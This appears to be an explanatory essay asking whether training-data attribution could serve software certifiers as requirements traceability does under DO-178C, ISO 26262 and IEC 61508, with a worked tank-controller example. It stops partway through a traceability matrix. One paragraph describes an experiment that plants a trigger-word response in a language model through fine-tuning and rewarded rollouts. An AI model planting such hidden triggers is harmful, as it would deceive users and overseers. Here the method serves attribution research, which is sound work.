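# Requirements Traceability in Certified Software as a Benchmark for Training-Data Attribution

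## What a requirements trace is and what training-data attribution is

Requirements traceability is the practice of keeping written links between what a piece of software must do and the design, code and tests that implement and check it. Engineers follow the links in both directions to check that nobody forgot a requirement and that every part of the program has a purpose. Standards for software whose failure can injure or kill people require these links. These standards include DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for industrial control and shutdown systems.

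Training-data attribution is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate how particular training examples shaped the behavior of a neural network, a kind of program that learns from data. Traces and attribution both connect a finished product to what went into it, which raises the question of whether attribution could give software certifiers some of what traces give them.

### Requirements, code and the links between them

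A requirement is a statement of something the software must do. The design sets out the components of the software and how they connect. The code is the text that programmers write and that a compiler turns into a running program, and a test runs the program and compares the result with what the requirement demands. A trace link is a recorded connection between two of these items. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, give about the smallest example there could be: a comment just above a function, containing only the number of the requirement that the function implements. Suppose requirement 123 for a tank controller reads "command the inlet valve to close when the pressure reading exceeds 300 kPa". The traced code might look like this:

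```c
/* REQ_123 */
bool close_inlet_valve(int pressure_kpa)
{
    return pressure_kpa > 300;
}
```

An engineer looked up the requirement, looked at the function, judged that the function implements the requirement, and typed the comment. The comment doesn't affect compilation or prove that the function is correct. Aravantinos and Diehl see a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, because somebody at least had to think about the justification before writing the link down.

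Requirement 123 is exact enough to program from without asking for more information, which makes it a low-level requirement in DO-178C's terms. It refines a high-level requirement, which might state only that the software shall protect the tank from overpressure, and it should have its own link to that parent. A derived requirement has no such parent because it arises from a design decision. For example, if the designers put the pressure sensor and the valve on separate computers, the messages between the two need a format and a timing, neither of which is in the high-level requirements. NASA's *SWE-052*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, covers a similar case and lets the project trace such a requirement to the design decision that produced it.

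Forward traceability lets a reader go from any requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it. This reveals design elements that nobody coded and requirements that nobody tested. Backward traceability lets a reader go from any piece of design, code or test to the requirement or recorded decision behind it. This reveals code and tests that serve no requirement, which NASA calls "orphan" elements. For example, if the valve function also closed the valve at two o'clock every night and no requirement accounted for it, that line would be an orphan. It might be left over from debugging, or it might reflect a real need that nobody wrote down. The project team and the assurance staff would have to settle which, and if they decided the line was necessary, they would add the missing requirement.

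Projects commonly keep their links in a traceability matrix, a table that lists each requirement beside its design sections, code and tests. One requirement may take several functions to implement, and one test may cover several requirements, but an empty cell signals a gap. The matrix also helps a team see what a change affects. If the pressure limit drops to 250 kPa, the row for requirement 123 lists the function to edit and the tests to run again. NASA warns that managing the links can be labor-intensive and advises assigning the job to a particular team member. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that DO-178C doesn't prescribe the order of work. A team may write the code first, the requirements later and the traces last, provided that the final documents are consistent with each other, though Aravantinos and Diehl don't recommend this order.

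Each standard has a scale of assurance levels that sets how much rigor a project needs, based on what happens if the software fails. DO-178C runs from Level A to Level E, and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a tool vendor's summary, matches the levels to the worst failure the software could contribute to: catastrophic for A, hazardous for B, major for C, minor for D, and no effect on safety for E. ISO 26262 uses ASIL A to D and IEC 61508 uses SIL 1 to 4, with D and 4 the strictest. NASA has its own software classes and requires fewer links when failure would be less serious. It requires links from requirements to verification in Classes A to D and F, but links from design to code only in Classes A to C.

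The assessor judges whether the evidence meets the standard, and may be a public authority, a delegate acting for it, or an independent reviewer. For civil aircraft in the United States, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance but does not require it. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level and, on request, give the agency any data it needs to confirm this. Assessors did not write the program and may know little about it beforehand. Traces give them a place to start, because they can pick a function and ask why it is there.

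### How a neural network gets its weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units, called neurons, joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, but the output depends largely on the weights, which are set by training rather than written by a programmer.

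A training example is one item of the data that a network learns from, such as a street photograph on which a person has drawn a box around each pedestrian. Early in training, the network puts its own boxes in the wrong places. A loss function turns the error into a single number, which is larger when the error is worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training algorithm shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more examples. A training run is the whole sequence of these steps, from the starting weights to the finished ones. Each photograph slightly shifts a great many weights, and these shifts are mixed in with those from all the other photographs.

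Training also depends partly on chance. Training programs usually draw the starting weights and the order of the examples from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. A different seed gives a somewhat different network from the same data. Aravantinos and Diehl say a developer has to record the seed, along with the loss function, the learning settings and the versions of the software and hardware. Together with the training data and the network's architecture (its arrangement of layers), that record should determine exactly one trained network.

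Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text or other material, which according to Bengio and colleagues takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the training examples are outputs that the model itself produces, which researchers call rollouts. Training rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the others, based on human preferences or an automatic check of, for example, a mathematical answer.

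### What attribution asks

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines data attribution as measuring the influence of each training entity on the model's behavior. Applying this definition requires specifying the behavior, the entity and the influence measure. The behavior must be measurable, such as the loss on one test photograph. The entity is most often a single training example, but it can be as small as a token (a word or a piece of one) or as large as an entire domain of data. The influence measure is the rule that assigns each entity a number, called its attribution score. The sign of the score shows whether the entity reinforced the behavior (positive) or worked against it (negative), and its size indicates how strongly.

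Attribution scores are meant to answer the question of how a model's behavior would differ if a given training example had been absent. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) takes this question as the principled starting point for the subject, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines an example's influence as the change in a chosen measurement when the example is removed from the training set. The direct test is to delete the example, retrain and compare. This is feasible for a small network and a handful of examples, but testing each of a million examples would take a million training runs, and one run of a large language model occupies a data center for weeks. Attribution methods therefore estimate the answer from gradients or from a limited number of retrained models, so most scores are predictions about training runs that nobody will carry out.

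Researchers do occasionally carry them out. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a language model of about 1.5 billion weights to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short round of fine-tuning introduced the association, and reinforcement learning then gave a bonus reward to some of the rollouts that contained QZXBT. When Nautiyal repeated the training without the rollouts that had earned the bonus, the share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 with three different seeds. Leaving out an equal number of randomly chosen rollouts did not change the share.

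That result answers the question clearly, though the numbers are small (a fall of 0.15 is three prompts out of 20) and come from early runs that predate the study's integrity checks. With one of the seeds, removing the rewarded rollouts did not eliminate the habit, which still appeared on about 65% of the prompts because the fine-tuning had already taught part of it.

The seed also complicates the question itself. In the main experiment of the same study, three runs with identical settings and different seeds ended with the habit at 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70. If one of those runs had also lacked a particular example, it would have been impossible to tell from the result alone whether the data or the seed made the difference. The definition in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* starts from the classical view of training as a fixed procedure that turns a dataset into weights. Applying that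 definition to real training requires holding the seed constant or comparing averages over several runs.

"Absent" can also mean several things. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing a document, slightly changing its weight in training, and replacing one mixture of data with another. It treats these as separate counterfactual questions and holds that an estimate for one does not support a conclusion about the others. Reinforcement learning adds a further choice because earlier rollouts change the model, which then generates the later rollouts, as *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes. After removing an early rollout, one could keep the later rollouts as logged or have the altered model generate new ones, and the two may well lead to different models. This choice does not arise with a fixed dataset. *Data Attribution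 in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that two counterfactuals which coincide in static learning differ once the learner shapes its own future data.

Attribution in this sense also differs from looking up a source. Matlin and colleagues call the search for the data that shaped a behavior contributive attribution, and the search for sources that support an output corroborative attribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that show how different the results can be. In the first, OLMoTrace, a text-matching tool, takes a model's short biography of Celine Dion and finds stretches of the same wording in the training data. In the second, a model is asked to translate a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese, and a gradient-based method picks out training text that alternates English and Chinese sentences about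 a pop singer's career. That text is useless as a source for the translation, but it may well have helped the model learn to translate. The comparison with requirements traces concerns contributive attribution.

### The question and its three tests

Traces let an assessor see why each part of a program exists. Nobody writes a network's weights for a stated reason, so there is no reason to record in a comment. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The training data is the most obvious place to look for what the specification leaves out. Attribution is the main technique for connecting a behavior to that data, but it estimates what caused the behavior, whereas a trace records a reason that somebody had.

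The properties that make trace links useful for ordinary code suggest three tests of whether an assessor could use attribution links for a trained network in the same way. The first, *completeness*, requires every behavior that matters to lead to the data behind it, and every piece of training data to lead to something it was there to teach. The second, *granularity*, requires the items at each end of a link to be small and definite enough for a reviewer to read them and judge whether the link makes sense. The third, *verifiability*, requires that someone other than the maker of a link be able to confirm that it is right. If a program computed the link, this includes having grounds to trust the program and the training records it used.

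## What DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 require to be linked

DO-178C names six links, one for each step from a system requirement to a test result, and waives some of them where a failure would do little harm. ISO 26262 applies one rule to every safety requirement in a vehicle. IEC 61508 lists sixteen links as techniques and recommends them more strongly as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. All three provide for links in both directions, but they differ in which requirements need links and how far into the program the links must reach. Which links a trained network fails to provide therefore depends on the standard and the level.

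### The chain in DO-178C

An aircraft project begins with system requirements, which describe what a whole piece of equipment must do. Engineers assign some of these to software. The software team turns them into high-level requirements, refines those into low-level requirements, and writes the source code. Testers write test cases, each with inputs and the result expected under a requirement. They turn the cases into test procedures, the instructions for running them, and keep the results. DO-178C requires a record of the links along this chain, called trace data (item 11.21 in its list of project documents).

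Pothon (2012) compares DO-178C with the previous edition in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* and explains that trace data was a new item. The standard requires each link to work in both directions but doesn't prescribe its form, so a team may use a matrix, a naming convention or a reference inside the code. The "REQ_123" comment in the tank controller would be enough if someone could also get from the requirement to the function, for example by searching for the number.

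The *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* (2023) covers the six links in the same order as DO-178C. Each link has a matching objective in Annex A of the standard, which lists what a project must show at each software level.

| Trace data | Linked items | Objective that checks the link | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.21.a | System requirements and high-level requirements | Table A-3, objective 6 | Level D |
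| 11.21.b | High-level and low-level requirements | Table A-4, objective 6 | Level C |
| 11.21.c | Low-level requirements and source code | Table A-5, objective 5 | Level C |
| 11.21.d | Requirements and test cases | Table A-7, objectives 3 and 4 | Level D for high-level requirements, Level C for low-level ones |
| 11.21.e | Test cases and test procedures | Table A-7, objective 1 | Level C |
| 11.21.f | Test procedures and test results | Table A-7, objective 2 | Level C |

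The links on the test side guard against different omissions. According to Pothon, the link between requirements and test cases helps the team check that every requirement has tests. The link between cases and procedures shows whether the procedures implement all the cases, and the link between procedures and results shows whether the team ran all the procedures. Table A-6 covers the test runs, in which the team shows that the compiled program complies with its requirements and handles abnormal inputs. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, counts trace data as part of the evidence for those runs even at Level D.

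Pothon adds that even a test of abnormal inputs must be based on a requirement. Before a tester can add a test that the tank controller survives a negative pressure reading, the team needs a requirement that states the correct response.

The objectives treat the existence of a link separately from its correctness. Holloway and Graydon rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument, in which three objectives support the claim that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements at Level D. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and trace to the system requirements. A requirement can trace to its parent without complying with it, as it would if the system requirement limited a tank to 300 kPa and the high-level requirement linked to it allowed 350 kPa.

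Level B also treats compliance and traceability objectives differently. Holloway and Graydon list ten objectives, apart from those on test coverage, that Level B requires someone other than the developer to check. They include the compliance of low-level requirements with high-level ones and of source code with low-level requirements, but none is a traceability objective. An attribution score that established only a connection between data and behavior would correspond to a traceability objective, the less demanding of the two kinds.

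Neither DO-178C nor its explanatory document, DO-248C, says why compliance, accuracy and traceability together are enough. Holloway and Graydon therefore had to assert without argument that they are sufficient for Level D. As a benchmark, DO-178C specifies which links must exist but is vague about how much confidence they justify.

### What drops out at Level D

At Level D the chain runs directly from the high-level requirements to the tests. The objectives to develop low-level requirements, derived low-level requirements and source code (numbers 4 to 6 in Table A-2) do not apply, and neither do the links to those items. Pothon describes this as fixing an inconsistency in DO-178B, which required design data and source code at Level D but had almost no objectives for verifying either. Dropping the requirement also made it easier to use commercial software, because vendors often do not disclose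 the design or source code.

Even after the change, a Level D project must be able to regenerate its software. Pothon remarks, "It seems difficult to regenerate the software without the source code!" According to a note in DO-248C, the code and the low-level requirements have to exist, but the applicant need not supply them as evidence.

An applicant can therefore get approval for a program with minor failure effects without showing the authority why any particular function exists. At this level, DO-178C's traceability rules require no more of a neural network's internals than of a commercial package's. The missing traceability chain becomes a problem from Level C upward.

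In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the main argument that the software is acceptable has the same two parts at Levels D and C: the high-level requirements are a sound refinement of the system requirements, and the compiled program satisfies the high-level requirements. Their first version for Level C also included the low-level requirements, but they later moved these into a separate argument about how much confidence the main one deserves. Several DO-178C experts agreed with the move. This suggests that tests against the high-level requirements are the evidence that the program works, and that the additional links into the code at Level C give further grounds for trusting those tests.

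### Versions, data files and the size of a unit

A traceability link is useful only if the items at both ends stay fixed. DO-178C therefore requires baselines, which are fixed versions of the project's documents and code, at every level from D to A. Holloway and Graydon point out that without baselines, nobody could establish traceability between an item and the items used to produce it.

The requirements also cover parameter data items, which are configuration tables or databases that a team can change separately from the program. Pothon explains that high-level requirements must define each item's structure, attributes and, where applicable, values. Verification must then show that the file contains no unintended element and that the values are correct and consistent, so a reviewer may have to justify a single entry in a table.

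DO-178C does not specify whether links to ordinary source code must point to a file, a function or a line. Item 11.21.c refers simply to "source code". Where a team uses a model, such as a block diagram, in place of written requirements, the checklist similarly leaves the reviewer to decide whether the links are granular enough to demonstrate compliance. The rule for object-oriented programs is more exact. When a class replaces a method it inherited from another, the team must link the requirements of the two versions. At Level A, traceability also extends to compiled code that has no direct counterpart in the source.

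### Derived requirements

DO-178B defined a derived requirement as one that might not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. Pothon reports that DO-178C shifted the definition toward a requirement's content, so a requirement with a parent also counts as derived if it specifies behavior beyond what the higher level specifies.

Suppose the high-level requirement for the tank is to protect it from overpressure, and a low-level requirement reads "close the inlet valve above 300 kPa and keep it closed until an operator presses reset". Closing the valve refines the high-level requirement, but the reset adds behavior beyond it. The low-level requirement is therefore derived, even though its row in the matrix looks complete.

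The software team must record why each derived requirement exists and pass the requirement and the reason to the engineers responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety. This applies to derived requirements from both the requirements and design stages. At Level D, it does not apply to low-level requirements, but derived high-level requirements must still go to the safety assessment.

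The handover matters because a programmer may not see the hazard. In the two-computer version of the tank controller, the designers might decide that the valve computer will reuse the last reading if a pressure message goes missing. This would seem a sensible default to a programmer, but a safety engineer would recognize that a cut cable could hide a rising pressure. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process for this kind of judgment and requires no safety analysis of its own. Its case for safety depends on the system requirements being right and on the derived requirements reaching people who can assess them.

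Pothon warns that identifying derived requirements correctly takes experience and maturity. If a team ties every requirement to some plausible parent, its traceability matrix will have no gaps, but the safety engineers will never hear about the reset.

DO-178C allows deactivated code, which traces to a requirement but is not meant to run in the current configuration, if the design includes a mechanism to keep it from running by accident. Extraneous code, which traces to no requirement, results from an error, and the team should remove it. Pothon notes one exception, for extraneous code that never reaches the compiled program, provided that procedures keep it out of future releases.

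Like the reset, much of a trained network's behavior goes beyond anything a written requirement specifies. Even if attribution showed which data produced such a behavior, DO-178C would still require a recorded reason for it and an assessment of its effect on safety.

### ISO 26262: three references for each safety requirement

Work under ISO 26262 starts from hazards. For a hazardous event, such as a car braking hard on a motorway for no reason, engineers set a safety goal and give it an ASIL. They refine the goal into functional safety requirements, then into technical requirements for the system, and finally into requirements for hardware and software. The traceability clause, Clause 6 of Part 8, covers every level of this hierarchy. Each safety requirement must have a reference to:

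- its source at the level above;
- the safety requirements derived from it at the level below, or its realization in the design;
- the specification of its verification, which sets out the tests or reviews that will check it.

In ISO 26262, a derived requirement is a child of a higher one and is defined by its link to that parent. This is nearly the opposite of what "derived" means in DO-178C, so a team that works to both standards has to keep the two meanings separate.

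Part 8 also governs the form of the requirements. Verification Academy's *Intelligent Requirements Traceability for ISO 26262*, an overview from the electronics design industry, lists five qualities a requirement should have: unambiguous, comprehensible, atomic, feasible and verifiable. An atomic requirement is one that nobody could sensibly split into several at the same level. If a single requirement covered both the force and the timing of a brake command, a link to a test of the force alone would make the whole requirement appear tested. According to the same overview, traces should show what changed in a requirement, who changed it, when and why. They also support confirmation measures, which are ISO 26262's checks on whether a project has achieved functional safety.

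Part 6 applies this to software. Clause 6 covers the software safety requirements, Clause 7 the architecture, Clause 8 the design and implementation of software units, and Clause 9 the verification of those units. A unit is the smallest piece of the architecture that a team can test separately, often a function or a small group of functions. According to a note in Clause 7, a verifiable architecture implies links in both directions between the architecture and the software safety requirements.

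The rule in Part 8 of ISO 26262 starts from the requirement, so following it would not by itself expose a unit that no requirement accounts for. Clause 9 of Part 6 partly closes this gap by requiring unit verification to provide evidence that the unit contains no undesired functionality. ISO 26262 therefore relies on verification for part of the check from code back to requirements, whereas DO-178C requires an explicit link from the code.

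Clause 6 of Part 8 is also narrower in scope, covering only safety requirements, while DO-178C covers all the requirements on the software. A braking computer may also run a convenience feature that has no safety requirement. The feature can stay outside the traceability chain if the team shows that it cannot interfere with the safety functions. Otherwise the team must develop it to the highest ASIL of the software around it.

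NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* shows how closely a requirement can be linked to its code. The document is part of a development process for SPARK, an Ada-based language for high-reliability software. Programmers can write a unit's safety requirements as contracts in the same file that declares the unit. A contract states what callers must provide and what the unit guarantees in return, and a proof tool can then check the code against it.

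NVIDIA also traces the standard itself. For each rule in the clauses it covers, a table lists the process steps that satisfy the rule and gives an argument for why they do. The argument may draw only on the steps in that row. An ordinary traceability matrix doesn't include these arguments, which give a reviewer who doubts a link something specific to dispute.

The three references are mandatory at every ASIL from A to D. The ASIL instead affects which methods ISO 26262 marks as recommended or highly recommended. For writing safety requirements, it highly recommends informal notation (such as plain prose) at ASIL A and B, and semi-formal notation (such as diagrams with a fixed syntax) at ASIL C and D.

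A high ASIL can also add links. ISO 26262 lets a team replace one requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels, for example two at ASIL B in place of one at ASIL D, if independent components implement them. The team must then trace the original requirement to both replacements and back.

### IEC 61508: links as graded techniques

IEC 61508 splits the subject between two of its parts. Part 7 describes techniques, and Part 3 contains the requirements for software, with tables that grade the techniques by SIL. Entry C.2.11 in Part 7 covers traceability. The University of Edinburgh's *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), a lecture on Part 7, reproduces a list of nine forward links and seven backward ones:

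| Items linked | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety needs and safety requirements | | ✓ |
| System safety requirements and software safety requirements | ✓ | |
| Software safety requirements and architecture | ✓ | ✓ |
| Software safety requirements and software design | ✓ | |
| Architecture and detailed design | | ✓ |
| Detailed design and code | | ✓ |
| Software design and the specifications for module and integration tests | ✓ | |
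| Design requirements for joining hardware and software, and the tests of the combination | ✓ | |
| Software safety requirements and validation plan | ✓ | ✓ |
| Software safety requirements and modification plan | ✓ | ✓ |
| Software design and verification plan | ✓ | ✓ |
| Rules for functional safety assessment and the assessment plan | ✓ | |

The code appears only once in the list, in a backward link to the detailed design. There is no forward link from design to code, so a missing function would have to be found another way, for instance through the tests that the design calls for. The list covers planning documents far more fully than DO-178C's trace data does. A modification plan, for example, needs links in both directions.

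Part 7 justifies the backward links on the grounds that an implementation decision with no requirement behind it adds complexity and may serve no real safety need. "Implementation" here covers more than code, so a decision about which data to train on could arguably fall under the backward rule as a decision about how to build the system. However, the list does not mention training data, and it assumes that a design lies between the requirements and the finished code.

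The tables for individual development phases in Annex A of the current Part 3 mark traceability as recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique should explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. This leaves more room for argument than DO-178C's objectives do. A team with a trained network could in principle propose other evidence in place of the link between design and code, but at SIL 3 and 4 it would have to persuade the assessor that the substitute was good enough.

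### The third edition of IEC 61508

The second edition of IEC 61508, which IEC (2010) published to replace the 1998 text, is still in force, but the third is close to publication. DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from Albania's national standards body, shows Part 3 entering the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026. Voting on Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, an entry in a standards catalog. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* and *IEC 61508-7 ED3* give the same stage and date for Parts 2 and 7. The catalog still lists all three parts as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its page *Standards Development*.

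The third edition of Part 3 moves the traceability requirements from the individual phases to a single new table in Annex A, alongside other management activities that run through the whole life of the software. This is Table A.11 in the 2025 draft for vote, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). Annex A is binding, so traceability remains a requirement. The new arrangement may encourage assessors to look for one continuous set of links where they now check each phase separately, but much will depend on how the requirements are worded and graded in the final table.

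Part 2, which covers the system and its hardware, clarifies its own traceability requirements in Annex B. The significant changes Genorma lists for Part 7 concern evidence from past use and material moved to another document, so the technique description in C.2.11 is probably largely unchanged.

The new edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a safety function needs and the systematic capability a piece of software achieves. Systematic capability expresses confidence, on a scale from SC 1 to SC 4, that the software is sufficiently free of design faults. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the British standards body's page for the draft, describes the techniques as graded against the required systematic capability. On artificial intelligence, the 2025 draft only refers readers to outside guidance.

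### The three standards side by side

DO-178C comes closest to requiring a complete chain, because at Levels A to C it covers every software requirement and requires two-way links to the code. ISO 26262 has the simplest rule and applies it at every ASIL, but only to safety requirements. IEC 61508 has the longest list of required links and the most flexible terms. None of the three specifies how much code a single link may cover, although ISO 26262 comes close with its testable unit.

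None of the three standards requires links to training data, and every chain begins with something that people wrote down or at least recognized as a need. A link from a behavior to training examples would therefore have to substitute for part of the chain between the requirements and the code.

| Standard | Links required | Finest unit | What varies with level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Two-way links from system requirements through high-level and low-level requirements to source code, and from requirements through test cases and procedures to results | Source code, with no fixed size; single values in parameter data files | Links to low-level requirements and code start at Level C; Level B adds independent checks of compliance; Level A adds compiled code that does not trace to the source |
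| ISO 26262 | From each safety requirement to its source, to its children or its realization, and to the specification of its verification | The software unit, the smallest piece that a team can test on its own | The links are the same at every ASIL; recommended methods, such as the notation for requirements, change |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Nine forward and seven backward links among safety needs, requirements, architecture, design, code, tests and plans | Code, linked back to the detailed design, with no fixed size | Recommended at SIL 1 and 2, highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 |

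## How an assessor checks the links and what audits find

An assessor has to check that the required links exist and that they are correct. Software can do most of the check for missing links by searching the traceability matrix for empty cells. Checking that a link is correct requires a person to read the items at both ends, and a large project has too many links for anyone to read them all.

### The steps of an assessment

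The 61508 Association (2024) publishes a template that assessors can fill in for IEC 61508-3. It belongs to a scheme called CASS (Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems) and has more than forty numbered items, each with a list of evidence to look for and a column for comments. In aviation, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) contain the agency's instructions to its staff and delegates for reviewing projects under DO-178C. The two documents differ in layout but set out much the same steps.

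The assessor starts by checking identifiers and versions. Item 6 of the template, on traceability, requires each software safety requirement to have a unique identifier, because a link to "REQ_123" is useless if two requirements share that number. Item 2, on baselines, requires the team to be able to rebuild any earlier version of the software and to keep the requirements, code, tests and development tools under version control. The links need the same protection, and the last two questions in the *Software Traceability Matrix Review Checklist* are whether the team has baselined the trace data and put it under the right category of change control.

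The assessor then checks the links in each direction. Item 6 requires a link from every software safety requirement up to the relevant system requirement. The guide that accompanies the template, The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, adds that at every phase somebody should be able to trace a piece of code, design or test back to a safety requirement. (A TOE, or target of evaluation, is one of the numbered items.) For the forward check, in items 41 to 45, the assessor looks for evidence that each stage, down to the source code, covers all the safety requirements of the stage before. To find code without a requirement, the assessor needs a list of functions taken from the program itself, because a list taken from the matrix would leave out the functions that nobody linked.

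The assessor then reads a representative sample of the software safety requirements, as item 4 of the template requires, to check that they derive from the system requirements and are precise and unambiguous. The 61508 Association advises assessors to pick requirements that are inherently difficult or that experience has shown to cause trouble, such as recently changed ones or ones that involve timing, interfaces or complex logic. If the sample turns up problems, the assessor takes more from the same area. This is a good way to find faults, but the sample isn't random, so the share of bad links in it can't be used to estimate the share in the whole project.

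The FAA calls sampling "the primary means of assessing the compliance" of a project. Its first example is to follow a trace from a system requirement through the design, source code and compiled code to the test results. Neither the FAA nor The 61508 Association sets a sample size.

For each link in the sample, the reviewer compares the two items it connects. Under requirement 123, the tank controller must close the inlet valve when the pressure exceeds 300 kPa. If the function compared the reading using "greater than or equal to", the link would point to the right function, but the function would close the valve at exactly 300 kPa, which is not required. The reviewer would also check that the expected result in the test came from the requirement, because a tester who had copied it from the code would have copied the mistake.

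Once a set of requirements is in a baseline, any new or altered requirement must trace to a change request. Item 37 requires an impact analysis for each change, which identifies the part of the software to edit, the documents to update and the phases of work to repeat. If the pressure limit dropped to 250 kPa, an assessor would expect to find the request, the analysis, the edited function and fresh test results. The history of changes is also evidence about the requirements, and item 6 requires the assessor to look further into any requirement that people found hard to agree on or kept rewriting.

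The team has to explain any gap, though a gap does not automatically mean failure. For instance, a reused component may contain functions that the new system doesn't need. Under item 21, the team can remove them, disable them, isolate them from the rest of the program, or test extensively to show that they don't interfere. FAA's *8110.49 Chg. 1* (2011), an older edition of the agency's guidelines, distinguishes findings from observations. A finding is a failure to show compliance with an objective, while an observation is a possible improvement that need not delay approval. Reviewers had to record the version of each item they examined and how they reached each finding, so that someone could reconstruct the reasoning years later.

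The 2011 edition also set out four reviews, covering the plans, the development work, the verification work and the finished product. The development and verification reviews typically took place once at least half of the relevant material was complete, which gave the team time to correct a bad habit before it affected the whole matrix. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) removed part of this chapter to give reviewers more flexibility. The number of reviews now depends on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience, and can be zero.

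IEC 61508 also specifies how independent the assessor should be. It recommends at least an independent person at SIL 1, meaning someone with no direct responsibility for the work, and a separate organization at SIL 4. At SIL 3, the minimum is an independent department or a separate organization, and The 61508 Association lists unfamiliar designs, complexity and new technology among the reasons to choose the organization. All three reasons would probably apply to a trained network in a SIL 3 shutdown system.

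### Structural coverage analysis

Links record which code is supposed to implement a requirement, while structural coverage analysis shows which code the tests run. A tool adds counters to the program, the team runs the tests it wrote from the requirements, and the tool reports every part of the code that never ran. The tests have to come from the requirements because if a tester wrote them by looking at the code and aiming for each line, the report would be clean even if the requirements didn't account for all the code.

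There are several degrees of coverage. Suppose a version of the tank controller contains this decision:

```c
if (pressure_kpa > 300 || (sensor_fault && !maintenance_mode)) {
    close_valve();
}
```

The valve closes if the pressure is too high, or if the sensor has failed and nobody is doing maintenance. Four tests are of interest:

| Test | Pressure above 300 kPa | Sensor fault | Maintenance mode | Valve |
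|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Off | Stays open |
| 2 | Yes | No | Off | Closes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Off | Closes |
| 4 | No | Yes | On | Stays open |

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and test 2 alone achieves that here. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false, so it takes tests 1 and 2. But neither test involves a sensor fault, so both would pass even if the programmer had forgotten about sensor faults.

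Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap by requiring tests that show each condition can change the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pressure, tests 1 and 3 only in the sensor fault, and tests 3 and 4 only in the maintenance mode. In each pair, the outcome changes. Trying every combination of three conditions would take eight tests, but MC/DC needs only these four. In general, a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for every combination. For example, a decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC and 1,024 for every combination.

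DO-178C requires statement coverage from Level C, decision coverage from Level B and MC/DC at Level A. Item 28 of the 61508 Association template has a similar scale. The tests must reach every entry point at all SILs, every statement from SIL 2 and every branch from SIL 3, and must achieve full MC/DC at SIL 4. A team that falls short must record a justifiable reason.

When the report lists code that never ran, there are four main explanations:

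- *A missing test.* A requirement accounts for the code, but no test exercises it. The team writes the test.
- *A missing requirement.* The code does something necessary that nobody wrote down. The team adds the requirement and then a test for it.
- *Dead code.* The code is there by mistake, and nothing can make it run in any operational configuration. The team removes it.
- *Deactivated code.* The code belongs to another configuration, and the team checks the mechanism that keeps it from running in this one.

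Coverage also makes up for links that are too coarse. The comment "REQ_123" sits above a whole function, so if someone added a line to that function to close the valve at two o'clock every night, the matrix would look no different. But a test written from requirement 123 would have no reason to set the clock to two, and decision coverage would show that the condition never came out true. (Carried over to training data, the same idea would mean looking for examples that no tested behavior depends on.)

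Coverage cannot reveal a function that nobody wrote, because there are no lines to leave untested. It also cannot reveal unwanted code that runs during every test.

### A worked matrix

Here is a larger part of the tank controller, with six requirements, eight functions and five tests. The last row is missing from the team's own matrix. A reviewer finds it by comparing the matrix with a list of the program's functions.

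| Requirement | What the software must do | Functions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| REQ_121 | Read the pressure every 50 ms and convert it to kPa | `read_sensor`, `to_kpa` | T1 |
| REQ_122 | Report a sensor fault if the reading is below 0 or above 600 kPa | `check_range` | T2 |
| REQ_123 | Command the inlet valve to close when the reading exceeds 300 kPa | `close_inlet_valve` | T3 |
| REQ_124 | Keep the valve closed until an operator presses reset | `hold_closed` | T4 |
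| REQ_125 | On a sensor fault, close the valve and sound the alarm | `handle_fault` | |
| REQ_126 | Log every valve command with the time | `log_command` | T5 |
| None | | `average_readings` | |

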